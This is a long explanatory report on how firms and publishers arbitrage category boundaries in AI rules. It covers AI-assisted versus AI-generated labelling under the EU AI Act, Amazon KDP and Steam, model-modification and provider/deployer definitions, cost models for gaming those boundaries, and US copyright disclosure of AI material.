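# Definitional arbitrage in AI rules: how the boundary between assisted and generated work is drawn, gamed and repaired

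## What a category boundary does in an AI rule, and why people move across it

Definitional arbitrage is the practice of arranging or describing an activity so that it falls into a less regulated category, without changing whatever the rule exists to address. Rules about artificial intelligence (AI) are open to it because most attach a duty, a payment or a right to a particular category, such as text that a machine wrote or a company that develops a system, rather than to everything that involves AI. The boundary is the line around the category. The trigger is the fact that puts a case on one side or the other, such as the part a person played in the writing.

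The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, has such a boundary for published text. According to the European Commission, publishers have had to tell readers since 2 August 2026 when AI text on a matter of public interest has had no human review or editorial control. Three weeks later, *Your EU AI Content Needs Human Review* (2026), by the proofreading firm Proofed, pointed companies to "a way around this", which was to have the text genuinely reviewed. It warned that the checklists many teams use fall short of a genuine review. The law firm Stephenson Harwood also reads the Commission's guidelines as excluding cursory checks.

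Suppose two publishers each have a machine-written article about a vaccine. One gives it to an editor, who checks the claims and corrects two of them. The other gives it to an employee, who opens the file and clicks "approve". Both articles appear without a label. Readers of the first get a human check in place of the label, but readers of the second get neither. The second publisher has tried definitional arbitrage through token human review, in which a person is placed in the process to satisfy a rule but does not examine the output in substance.

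### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Tax law has long distinguished lawful avoidance, in which a person arranges things so that no tax is owed, from unlawful evasion, in which a person hides or ignores a tax already owed. A publisher who stops using AI for health stories avoids the labeling duty, and one who forges a record of a review that never took place evades it. It is less clear which term fits the employee who clicks "approve".

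The legal scholar Leo Katz used the word "avoision" for such cases in his 1996 book *Ill-Gotten Gains*. The Boston Fed's review of the book, *From Our Bookshelf* (1999), retells one of his examples. A shoemaker wants a tax deduction for the $1,000 he plans to give his son each year, but gifts are not deductible. His lawyer suggests that he give the son $10,000 once, borrow the money back for the business, and pay $1,000 a year in interest, which is arguably deductible. The son gets his $1,000 a year either way. Katz, as the reviewer understands him, holds that the difference in form matters and that the loan is legitimate. A reader who judges acts by their results will see a disguised gift. Much the same disagreement arises when a regulator has to decide whether a click counts as a review.

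Writers use "avoision" in two senses. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) reports Katz's sense, which is conduct that is not clearly either lawful avoidance or illegal evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the word to the AI Act, and requires that the conduct comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent, and bring the firm some benefit over plain compliance. In this second sense, avoision is lawful by definition. A firm choosing its label usually cannot tell which sense describes its position. Yew and colleagues note that courts have yet to interpret the Act, and that some of the maneuvers they describe may turn out not to work. A useful working definition combines both senses, treating avoision as conduct that defeats a rule's purpose while keeping to its letter, as far as anyone can tell at the time.

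Definitional arbitrage falls under the wider term "regulatory arbitrage". Pollman quotes the law professor Victor Fleischer, who in 2010 described regulatory arbitrage as exploiting a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment. In *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Murray (2026) finds little agreement on the term's scope and argues that applying it to every kind of legal avoidance encourages a fatalistic view that all regulation is futile.

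Jurisdictional arbitrage exploits differences between the laws of different places. Before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users. Categorical arbitrage changes the heading under which an activity falls, and can be done within one jurisdiction. Pollman gives the example of Uber, which avoided the costs of employing its drivers by classing them as something other than employees. Definitional arbitrage is a kind of categorical arbitrage that exploits the wording of a definition. Pandora, an internet radio company, bought a broadcast radio station to count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties. The statute did not forbid this, and its drafters had not thought of it.

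### Three boundaries and the technology under them

Three boundaries recur in AI rules. The first is between AI-assisted and AI-generated work. Machine contribution to a text or picture is a matter of degree, and each rule sets its own threshold. Rules on automated decisions draw a closely related distinction between decisions made by a person and decisions made by a system. The second boundary is between a modified model and a new one, and the third is between the developer of a system and its deployer, the party that puts it to use. The last two are hard to understand without some idea of how a model is made.

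An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers that are set during training. To train a language model, a computer hides a word in a passage of text, or stops before the next one, and has the model guess it. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe this as self-supervision, since the text supplies both the question and the answer. The result is a general-purpose model, which can draft letters, write code or sort job applications without being trained specifically for any of them. A task-specific system learns one job from labeled examples, such as past loan applications marked with whether the borrower repaid.

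Regulators often identify the largest models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs counts as carrying "systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, selected set of material, such as a hospital's discharge letters. It usually needs far less computation than the first training. Wang and colleagues point out that whoever fine-tunes a model need not know how it was built, and the original builder need not know what others will do with it. Fine-tuning often changes parameters throughout the model, although Yew and colleagues describe only the variant that trains the last layer. Prompting changes the instructions the model receives but none of its parameters. Yew and colleagues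 expect some firms to prefer prompting because a firm that has only written new instructions can argue that it has not substantially modified the system, even where fine-tuning would have produced the same behavior.

Distillation trains a small model to reproduce a large model's answers to a great many questions. Every parameter in the small model may be new, and its training may have used little computation, yet much of its ability comes from the large one. A fine-tuned model derives nearly all of its parameters from the original, although its behavior may have changed a good deal. Whether a model counts as "new" under a rule therefore depends on whether the rule is based on parameters, computation or abilities.

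Several parties usually stand between the first training run and the people the system affects. For example, a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, a software company fine-tunes it to rank job applicants and sells the product under its own name, and an employer buys and uses the product. The AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. US laws tend to use the term "developer" instead. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority in professional activity. In the example, the laboratory is the provider of a model, the software company is the provider of a hiring system, and the employer is a deployer. The software company is also a downstream modifier, a party that changes a model made by someone else. Providers carry most of the duties, so each party has some reason to describe its own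 part as small.

### The rules and their dates

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, requires disclosure in certain other cases, and leaves most AI alone. Its duties take effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national bodies meant to support them were late. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses that the amendment left much of the Act unchanged, including the duties on general-purpose models.

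| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including disclosure of deepfakes and of some published text |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026; new bans concerning AI that produces non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
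| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already covers (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The Act's start dates also create a boundary. A high-risk system that is on the market before its start date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, except for systems for public authorities, which have until 2030. The delay to the start dates gave firms more time to prepare, and also to launch before the duties apply. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and keeps each update modest may stay outside the high-risk duties for years, while a competitor that launches a similar tool a month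 later has to meet all of them.

US rules are more scattered. Copyright protects human authorship, and the US Copyright Office asks people registering a work to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. Union agreements base pay and credit on who did the writing. Under the 2023 agreement between the Writers Guild of America and the Hollywood studios, for example, AI-generated text does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a screenwriter's credit.

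Colorado passed a law in 2024 that set requirements for developers of high-risk systems, and California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Law professors propose a three-part test for what counts as AI slop* (2026), the California act applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio but not text. The vaccine article from the opening example could therefore need a label in the EU but not under the California act.

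A definition can also fit its rule poorly when nobody is gaming it. Wang and colleagues cite a New York bill that defines AI as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", although its provisions on the theft of model parameters clearly concern generative models.

### When changing category pays

Fleischer's account, as Pollman reports it, contains a simple test: the planning is rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. For AI rules the test needs one more element, the chance that an authority rejects the new label. Let C be the compliance cost that the firm avoids by moving category, R the cost of rearranging its business or product, q the probability that the label fails, and P the penalty if it does. A firm that complies pays C. A firm that moves pays R for certain and, with probability q, has to pay C after all with P on top.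 Moving is the cheaper course when

R + q(C + P) < C, which is the same as q < (C − R) / (C + P).

Yew and colleagues cite an upper estimate of €400,000 for C, the cost of bringing a system into compliance with the AI Act. If R is €60,000 and P is €1,000,000, both invented for illustration, the right-hand side is 340,000 divided by 1,400,000, or about 24 percent. A firm that thinks its label has less than a 24 percent chance of failing can expect to save money by moving.

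There is some reason to doubt the €400,000 figure. It matches one that Mueller gave in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, as the most a small or mid-sized firm would pay when deploying one high-risk system. The researchers whose study lay behind that figure objected. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), they put the cost of a new quality management system, the internal procedures that the Act requires of high-risk providers, at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. They suspected that the think tank had added the €330,000 and the €71,400 together. A firm that already has such a system pays much less. An opinion piece hostile to the Act, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, claims higher initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a firm of 50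 people.

Penalties vary even more. The fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover that Yew and colleagues mention are for the banned practices. For breaches of the transparency duties, and of most high-risk duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of global turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two applies, and the 2026 amendment extends that treatment to somewhat larger companies, the "small mid-caps". The table keeps R at €60,000 and changes the other terms.

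| Case | C | P | Moving pays while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | €400,000 | €1,000,000 | 24% |
| Lowest set-up cost in CEPS | €193,000 | €1,000,000 | 11% |
| Highest initial cost in The Parliament Magazine | €600,000 | €1,000,000 | 34% |
| Authority corrects the label and imposes no fine | €400,000 | €0 | 85% |
| Maximum fine of €15 million | €400,000 | €15,000,000 | 2% |
| Small firm with €2 million turnover, maximum fine of 3% | €400,000 | €60,000 | 74% |

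The last three rows differ only in the penalty, and the threshold runs from 2 percent to 85 percent. If an authority treats a failed label as an honest mistake, the firm has little to lose by trying it, and for a very small firm even the largest possible fine hardly changes this. Lawmakers reasonably spare small firms ruinous fines, but as a result the firms least able to afford compliance also have the most to gain from a doubtful label.

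q can also be split into two factors, the chance that somebody examines the case and the chance that the label fails once they do. If half of all examined labels would fail, a regulator in the first example has to examine about 49 percent of cases before moving is no longer worthwhile. Few regulators examine anywhere near that many. For published text the first factor may be especially small, because nothing on the page shows whether the rule was triggered. *Who has to say it was AI?*, a study of disclosure in newsrooms, points out that an article without a label may be the work of a person, fall outside the rule or fall within the exception. A reader can't tell which of these applies.

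R depends a great deal on the kind of trigger. If the trigger is a physical or technical fact, crossing the boundary means rebuilding something, but if it is a description, a new sentence in the product documentation may be enough. The 2026 amendment contains a trigger of the descriptive kind. Certain AI systems are high-risk when they serve as safety components, which according to the recitals depends on the system's intended purpose as determined by the provider. Functions for convenience or performance do not count.

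The incentive to cross a boundary also depends on whether duties rise all at once or in steps. At a cliff, where they rise all at once, a firm that moves just below the line saves the whole of C. If the €400,000 instead rose in ten equal steps of €40,000, a firm that could move down one step for €60,000 would spend more than it saved, however low the risk of rejection.

The formula leaves out time and the firm's attitude to risk. A firm whose label fails after three years has still saved about €214,000 in upkeep, at CEPS's rate, unless the penalty takes it back. P should also include losses beyond the fine, which make arbitrage less attractive. Pollman argues that regulatory arbitrage is not more common partly because firms can lose public standing. London's transport authority refused Uber a new license in 2017, citing among other things software that some companies in the group had used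 to evade regulators elsewhere. Uber won a license back the next year, but it was shorter than usual and came with conditions. Fleischer adds the reputation and ethics of the lawyers who design such schemes, though he thought these counted for little in practice.

The sum describes an incentive but does not show how many firms act on it. In 2025, Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act and relied largely on precedents from other fields.

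### Moves in the other direction, and moves the rule wants

C can be any difference in value between two categories, not only a cost of compliance, so the incentive may point toward more human involvement or toward more AI. Someone who wants to register a copyright has reason to overstate the human share of the work, since protection depends on it. A seller may have reason to overstate the AI's share. "AI-washing" is the marketing of a product as AI when people or simple hand-written rules do most of the work. Yew and colleagues describe the reverse, in which a firm wraps an AI system in conventional software to argue that the whole is not AI. A company might call a product AI in its advertisements and deny that the same product is AI in its letters to a regulator.

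Not every move across a boundary is arbitrage. CEPS notes that the AI Act, as the Commission first proposed it, treated AI in education as high-risk only where it assessed students or determined access to education. If a company removes the grading function from its tutoring product and keeps the practice exercises, the product leaves the high-risk category and students' marks no longer depend on it. The Act has then worked as intended, and faster than an inspection would have. If another company keeps the grading function but presents the product as a general-purpose tool that schools happen to use, students face the same risk as before. Yew and colleagues expect this second move because the duties on general-purpose models are lighter.

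The two companies are easy to tell apart because one removed the risk to students and the other did not. A developer that keeps its training run just under 10^25 operations is a harder case. If the smaller model is also less capable, the threshold has held back the kind of model it was aimed at. If distillation or better methods make the smaller model as capable as one above the line, the developer has avoided the extra duties while the public faces the same risk. The compute count is the same in both cases, so only tests of what the model can do would distinguish them.

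## Deciding when text, images or sound count as AI-generated

Machines can contribute to a work to varying degrees, so a rule about AI-generated content needs a test for which mixed works it covers. Drafters can choose among three tests. An origin test depends on whether a machine made the first version, a change test on how far a machine altered what a person supplied, and a responsibility test on whether a person reviewed the result and takes responsibility for it. Amazon and the video game shop Steam use versions of the origin test. The EU's AI Act applies the change test to companies that supply AI tools and the responsibility test to publishers that use them, so one article can fall under both.

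### Origin: what made the first version

*New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content* (Cader, 2023) reported that September that Amazon had added questions about AI to its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP). Amazon still uses the definition Cader quoted. Under Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, text, images and translations are AI-generated if an AI tool created them, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". They are AI-assisted if the author created them and used AI to edit, refine or check them, or used AI only to brainstorm. Authors must tell Amazon about generated content, including cover art, but need not mention assisted content. The disclosure rule also applies when an author edits and republishes an older book.

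The clause about substantial edits is the most useful part of this definition because it prevents any amount of later work from moving a book into the lighter category. Otherwise, the seller of a machine-written book could argue that the edits had made it a human one, and Amazon would have to decide how many edits were enough. The clause is somewhat harsh, since a novelist who generates a chapter and then rewrites every sentence still has to declare it, although little of the machine's text may be left.

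Amazon's guidelines are weaker when the author writes first, because they set no limit on how far the machine may then edit, refine or "otherwise improve that content". An author who writes a poor chapter and has a model rewrite all of it at the same length seems to stay within the assisted category, while one who has a model write the chapter and then rewrites it by hand falls outside it. The second book may contain far more human prose, yet only its author has anything to declare. It is less clear what happens when an author writes a 300-word sketch and asks a model to "improve" it into 3,000 words, since Amazon could reply that the author never created the other 2,700.

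On Steam, Valve's online shop for PC games, disclosure depends on both whether material is AI-generated and where it ends up. Under the form Valve revised in January 2026, developers must disclose ready-made AI assets only if these appear in marketing or in content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes Valve as saying that it is not concerned with "efficiency gains" from AI tools but with content such as artwork, sound, narrative and localisation. Developers need not disclose code helpers, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*.

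This spares developers from declaring every spreadsheet and code suggestion, which would soon have put a disclosure on nearly every game and made disclosures useless to players. But it also leaves out a lot. If a studio generates 500 character designs, picks ten, and has its artists redraw them, most of the design work was done with AI, but people made the drawings that ship. A studio that wants to avoid a disclosure on its store page therefore has reason to have people do the last step, while an author on KDP has reason to do the first step themselves.

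Even developers who want to follow the rules do not always know where the line is. Crystal Dynamics, the studio behind a *Tomb Raider* remake, put an AI disclosure on the game's Steam page, although the finished game was to contain only "human-crafted" content. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* called this confusing, since under the January wording such a game should need no disclosure. The studio may have disclosed out of caution. If many studios do the same, players will see the notice on games with no AI content and learn less from it.

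### Change: how far the machine altered the input

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems produce. Readers normally cannot see these marks. Providers need not mark output where the system only assists with standard editing, or where it does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt.

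The Commission explains these terms in guidelines, which are not binding; only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in a communication of 20 July because the duties were about to start, and put off formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, lists them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. This section uses the definitions and examples in the July text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), but anyone who cites a paragraph in a dispute should take it from the adopted version.

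In the July text, standard editing means preparing existing content for publication without creating new content, for example by making small edits to grammar, readability and format. Editing is no longer standard once it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". An alteration of the input is substantial if the system has significantly manipulated the input or its meaning, which the Commission would judge case by case. Output that contains human material is not exempt, so a provider has to mark a text that is half human and half synthetic.

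The Commission also gives examples on both sides of the line.

| Material | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar and spelling; minor stylistic polish; translation; transcripts of conversations | Summaries; paraphrase or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Images | Cropping and sharpening; removing red-eye; blurring faces; deleting backgrounds; turning black-and-white into color | Adding, removing or replacing people or objects so that the meaning changes; replacing faces; altering skin color or body shape |
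| Audio | Noise reduction that leaves the meaning alone; equalisation | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice |
| Video | Rescaling; limited stabilisation; small changes of playback speed | Realistic footage of events that did not happen |

Providers can apply most of this list without much trouble, but some of the entries are inconsistent with each other. A machine translation needs no mark even though the author wrote none of its words, while a summary needs one even if it consists largely of the author's own words. The likely reason is that a translator aims to keep all the content, whereas anyone who summarises has to decide what to leave out. The distinction is sensible as long as the translation is good. If a system translates "may reduce the risk" as "reduces the risk" in an article about a drug, the meaning has changed, but the exemption for translation does not require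 accuracy.

Translation is also classified differently from one rule to another. Amazon counts AI translations as generated content, and Valve requires developers to disclose AI localisation. The AI Act itself does not treat translation quite uniformly. The Commission's examples of text exempt from the publisher's separate labeling duty include an AI-supported translation that a person has reviewed. That example would be pointless if translations never needed a label, so the missing mark does not show that an unreviewed translation can be published without a label.

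Under the definition, editing stops being standard if it affects meaning, style *or* intent, but the example of rewriting that needs a mark changes style, structure *and* meaning. A tool that turns a dull official notice into lively prose, with the same facts in the same order, changes the style but not the meaning. A regulator would rely on the definition and demand a mark, while the provider would point to the example and say that none is due. Expansion, where a user pastes in rough notes and receives a finished article, is not listed on either side. It seems unlikely to count as standard editing, since most of the sentences are new, but a provider could still argue that the notes and the article mean the same thing.

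Another difficulty is whether to assess outputs singly or together. The Commission looks at whether the system manipulated the input significantly "during its output generation process", which most naturally means one output at a time. A user who asks for ten rounds of light polish may end up with a text that no longer resembles the original, although each round was minor. Very short outputs, such as single words and captions, are outside the marking duty. The provider of a tool that suggests a few words at a time might claim that exclusion for each suggestion, even when a writer accepts enough of them to fill a paragraph. The guidelines do not deal with either case.

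The change test also does not consider where the input came from. If a user pastes in text that another model wrote and asks only for corrections, the second tool changes very little and does not have to mark the result. Its provider usually cannot know the source of the pasted text. The first tool should have marked its output, but the corrected text will be marked only if that mark survives copying and correction.

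A company cannot exempt all of a writing tool's output from marking by calling the tool a proofreader. When a system both generates text and makes minor corrections, the Commission applies the exemption only to the minor corrections. The same chatbot must therefore mark a summary but may leave a corrected letter unmarked, because the rule depends on what the tool did to each text.

### Pictures and sound that could deceive

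Marks are meant to be read by software. Article 50(4) also requires deployers to tell the public about deepfakes, which are AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This duty depends on the effect on the audience, and neither the origin of the material nor the size of the alteration decides it alone.

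The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic picture of an invented person can therefore be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The classification depends on how the foreseeable audience would take the content, not on whether the deployer intended to deceive. If that audience includes children or people who know little about AI, content that would mislead them may count as a deepfake.

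The same technique can therefore be treated differently depending on context. If a newspaper clones the voices of its regular podcast presenters to discuss the news, the result is a deepfake. An AI voice for an audiobook character is not a deepfake if nobody is deceived about who is narrating. An advertisement can show a real car against an AI-generated landscape as long as the picture does not mislead buyers about the car. A substantial change to the background of a news photograph, beyond standard editorial practice, may well need a label, because people look at news photographs to find out what happened.

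A test based on a work's effect on its audience is hard to game by rearranging the steps of production, since the audience sees the same picture either way. It is also hard to apply in advance, and two careful editors could disagree about whether an advertisement meets it. Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works face lighter disclosure requirements, which gives a deployer some reason to describe a doubtful video as satire. The Commission tries to prevent this by requiring that the nature of the work be evident to the people who see it. A work that is both informative and creative is treated as informative.

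### Responsibility: who reviewed the text and answers for it

Under Article 50(4), a publisher need not label AI text on matters of public interest if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. There is no such exception for deepfakes. An editor who checks and approves a realistic AI picture of a flood still has to label it, but the AI-written article beside it can run without a label if it meets both conditions.

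The Commission interprets public interest broadly. Its interpretation covers an article on a lifestyle website that compares diets for a disease, and a listed company's investor reports. It excludes fantasy novels, as well as ordinary product descriptions unless they make claims about matters such as health or sustainability. Text that only a closed private group can read does not count as published.

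Either human review or editorial control meets the first condition. Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment deliberately examine the substance of the text and check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor exercises control in practice, with authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. A small health website with no medical expert on its staff would find human review difficult. Editorial control does not explicitly require expertise in the subject, but the editor must check information and sources and be able to refuse to publish.

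The Commission does not accept any of the following as human review: spelling and grammar checks, automated review, the mere existence of an editorial policy, or quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the substance. One of its examples of insufficient review is an article that a second AI system reviews and edits before a human editor glances over the grammar. Clicking "approve" on the vaccine article is also insufficient, because the review replaces the label and a click does not show whether the text is true.

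The definition of review does not require a second person. A doctor who prompts a model for an article on asthma and then checks each claim against the literature appears to qualify as the reviewer. An independent reviewer would probably catch more mistakes, particularly because the person who asked for an article is inclined to like it. A drafter who wants an independent reviewer would have to require one explicitly.

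If an AI system substantively modifies, supplements or reformulates a text after the editor has signed off, the text counts as AI-generated again and loses the exception, because the editor can only answer for the version they saw. Many publishing systems add material late, such as a summary at the top of the page or a shorter version for a phone app. If a model writes these after approval, the editor has not approved them. Automatic correction of a comma after sign-off should not void the exception, since the Commission refers to substantive interventions. A publisher can avoid the problem by freezing the text at sign-off and sending every later change by a model back to the editor.

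The second condition, editorial responsibility, means ultimate legal responsibility for publication. The responsible person, organisation or function must be identifiable, with contact details somewhere easy to find, such as a website's terms and conditions. This light burden seems unlikely to deter anyone, but it gives harmed readers and regulators someone to contact.

Whether the responsibility test is a good one depends on what the label is for. The Commission gives several aims for Article 50, including reducing misinformation and enabling people to recognise AI-produced content. A real review serves the first aim, perhaps better than a label would. It does nothing for the second, because a text written entirely by a machine can appear without any visible sign of its origin once an expert has checked it. The test therefore suits a drafter who wants somebody to check the text and be answerable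 for it, but not one who wants readers to know who wrote it. The first drafter may even welcome the incentive the test creates, since publishers who dislike the label can avoid it by hiring editors.

A gap remains for lightly edited human text because the exemption for standard editing covers the provider's duty to mark text but not the publisher's duty to label it. Read literally, the rule could treat a blogger's own article on a local election as "manipulated" once a grammar tool has corrected it. It would be strange to require a label when the tool's maker did not have to mark the text. The blogger also knows the content and is responsible for it, which may count as review. Still, the view that the blogger needs no label is a reasonable reading of the rule that its wording does not state.

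### How the EU code lost its definition

The Act requires disclosure but does not prescribe what a label looks like, so independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice with the Commission's support. Under the first draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in December, signatories were to sort content into two classes. "Fully AI-generated" content was what a system had produced autonomously, "without human authored authentic content". "AI-assisted" content was mixed work in which AI affected meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone or, for text on matters of public interest, substantially affected the content. Examples were removing an object from a picture, rewriting or summarising human text, imitating a particular person's style, and applying beauty filters that change a person's apparent age.

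In Amazon's rule, "assisted" is the class that nobody has to declare. In the first draft of the code, both classes carried a label, and the icon was to show which applied. A publisher accustomed to Amazon's terms could easily have read the draft as an exemption. (Text with human review and a responsible publisher was exempt in either class, as the Act provides.)

The definitions would have been easy to exploit. Fully generated content could contain no authentic human material, so adding one human-written paragraph to a machine-written article would probably have moved it to the milder-sounding "assisted" class, even if nine-tenths of the text was synthetic. Signatories would also have had to decide when AI's effect on a text became substantial, because below that point no label applied. Each of the draft's two boundaries would have needed its own enforcement.

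The second draft, published in March 2026, has neither class. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), the taxonomy was "completely removed" in a revision meant to simplify the code and reduce the burden of compliance. Under the draft (European Commission, 2026), a label consists mainly of the letters "AI". Signatories may add a few words such as "Generated with AI" or "Manipulated with AI", and if only part of a text comes from AI, they need to label only that part. Publishers that rely on the review exception must record who holds editorial responsibility and what measures and staff they devote to review. Recording how AI was involved is optional.

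The final code appeared on 10 June 2026. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, summarises its main commitments for publishers: an icon or label that people notice at once, and suitable policies for human review or editorial control before publication. News organisations and other media services may rely on their existing editorial procedures. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) says that signatories must use the Commission's icon or an equivalent, and that the labelling of text applies to publications without human review. Neither account describes a separate class for assisted work. Companies can comply without signing the code, and signing does not guarantee compliance.

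AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a commentary written shortly after the second draft, suggests a less friendly explanation of the change between drafts. On this account, the Commission tried to define the most important boundary in the scheme and removed the definition because it proved unworkable. The deployers whom the rule is meant to govern must now make the decision themselves, without criteria.

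The official explanation is convincing on the two labels. Article 50(4) requires a publisher to disclose that text is artificially generated or manipulated, and the duty is the same in either case. Dropping the distinction therefore weakened no legal duty, and it removed a temptation to add a token human paragraph. AI Central is probably right that the definitions would not have held, but nobody needed the separate labels, so little was lost.

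The criticism is stronger when applied to the line between needing a label and not needing one. That line is in the Act, so no edition of the code could remove it, and in March deployers had little help in finding it. The July guidelines gave some help by explaining review and listing edits. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their main reference. But the lists concern the provider's mark, so publishers have to apply them by analogy. In effect, publishers now have to ask whether the review was good enough instead of how much AI is too much. That is also a matter of degree, but editors have some experience in judging it.

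The distinction partly survives. The second draft provided for a task force to study an interactive icon that readers could click to learn whether content was fully AI-generated or which parts AI had modified. As long as no duty depends on this information, a publisher has less to gain from mislabelling content.

### One article under three tests

Suppose a local newspaper runs a 900-word article about a council's vote to close a swimming pool, and later reprints it in a book sold through KDP, so Amazon's rule applies too. The newspaper could use AI in four ways.

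| Use of AI | Origin (Amazon) | Change (Article 50(2), mark by the tool's provider) | Responsibility (Article 50(4), label by the newspaper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outlines, a reporter writes | Assisted | Mark on the outline, none on the article | No label |
| A reporter writes, AI polishes | Assisted, however heavy the polish | No mark for grammar and minor style; mark for rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | No label if an editor reviews the polished version; label if AI rewrote it and nobody did |
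| A reporter writes, AI adds a summary | Summary probably generated, article not | Mark on the summary | Label on the summary unless an editor reviewed it |
| AI drafts, a reporter edits | Generated, however heavy the edits | Mark on the draft | No label if the editing amounted to review; label if it only tidied the grammar |

None of the three tests counts the outlined article as AI-generated, because it contains none of the machine's sentences. This is convenient but not obviously right. An outline may determine that the article opens with the cost of repairs and mentions the swimming club only in the last paragraph, and those choices influence readers more than any polishing does. A rule meant to address who chose a story's angle would need a different test.

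The rules begin to differ when a model heavily polishes a reporter's work. If it thoroughly rewrote a clumsy draft, Amazon counts the article as AI-assisted, but the provider has to mark the output. The rules differ more when the model wrote the full draft. Amazon then requires a declaration even if the reporter replaced most of the sentences, and the provider had to mark the text as soon as the tool produced it. The newspaper, however, does not have to label the article if the reporter checked the facts, somebody had authority to reject the piece, and the paper takes responsibility for it.

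A publisher who wants the lighter category would change a different step of its process under each test. Under the origin test, it would have a reporter spend ten minutes typing rough paragraphs before the model turns them into an article. The first version would then be human, although the model would still write almost all the final wording. Amazon could object that the reporter did not really create the content, but it would then have to inspect a draft that authors have no general duty to keep.

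Dividing the work can make it easier to avoid a mark under the change test. The newspaper's staff could ask for several rounds of light improvements to each paragraph instead of one thorough rewrite. They could also have the model translate a foreign agency's machine-written report, since translation needs no mark. The newspaper gains little from this because the marking duty falls on the provider, but a provider that wants fewer marks on its output could build a tool that offers changes in small pieces.

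Under the responsibility test, the obvious way for the newspaper to avoid the label is to run the AI summary tool before the editor's sign-off instead of after it. The editor then reads the summary, which is what the exception is supposed to encourage. A more worrying tactic is to keep the steps in the same order but make the review less thorough. If one editor signs off 200 such articles in an eight-hour day, the editor has 2.4 minutes for each. Reading 900 words at 240 words a minute takes nearly four minutes, without checking any facts.

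## Deciding how much of a work a human authored: copyright and patents

An editor's review can exempt an AI-written article from the EU's labelling requirement. In the United States, that review gives the newspaper no copyright in the AI-written sentences, because US copyright protects only what a person authored and reviewing a sentence is not authoring it. If the editor rewrites three paragraphs, the newspaper may own the copyright in those three. A publisher can avoid the EU label by hiding from readers how much of an article AI wrote. An author who hides this from the US Copyright Office may obtain a registration certificate that covers more than they created.

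Copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work, but owners of American works generally need to register before they can sue. The registration certificate also creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid and that the facts stated in the certificate are true, so a defendant who disputes either has to prove otherwise.

### What an applicant has to declare

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) took effect on 16 March 2023. By then, some applicants had begun to name AI tools as authors, while others mentioned them only in the acknowledgments.

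1. Pick out the AI-generated parts of the work and set aside any that are *de minimis*, meaning too slight to matter.
2. Use the Standard Application, since the shorter forms have no field for excluding material.
3. Describe the human contribution under "Author Created". Someone who arranged human and machine material can claim the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the two.
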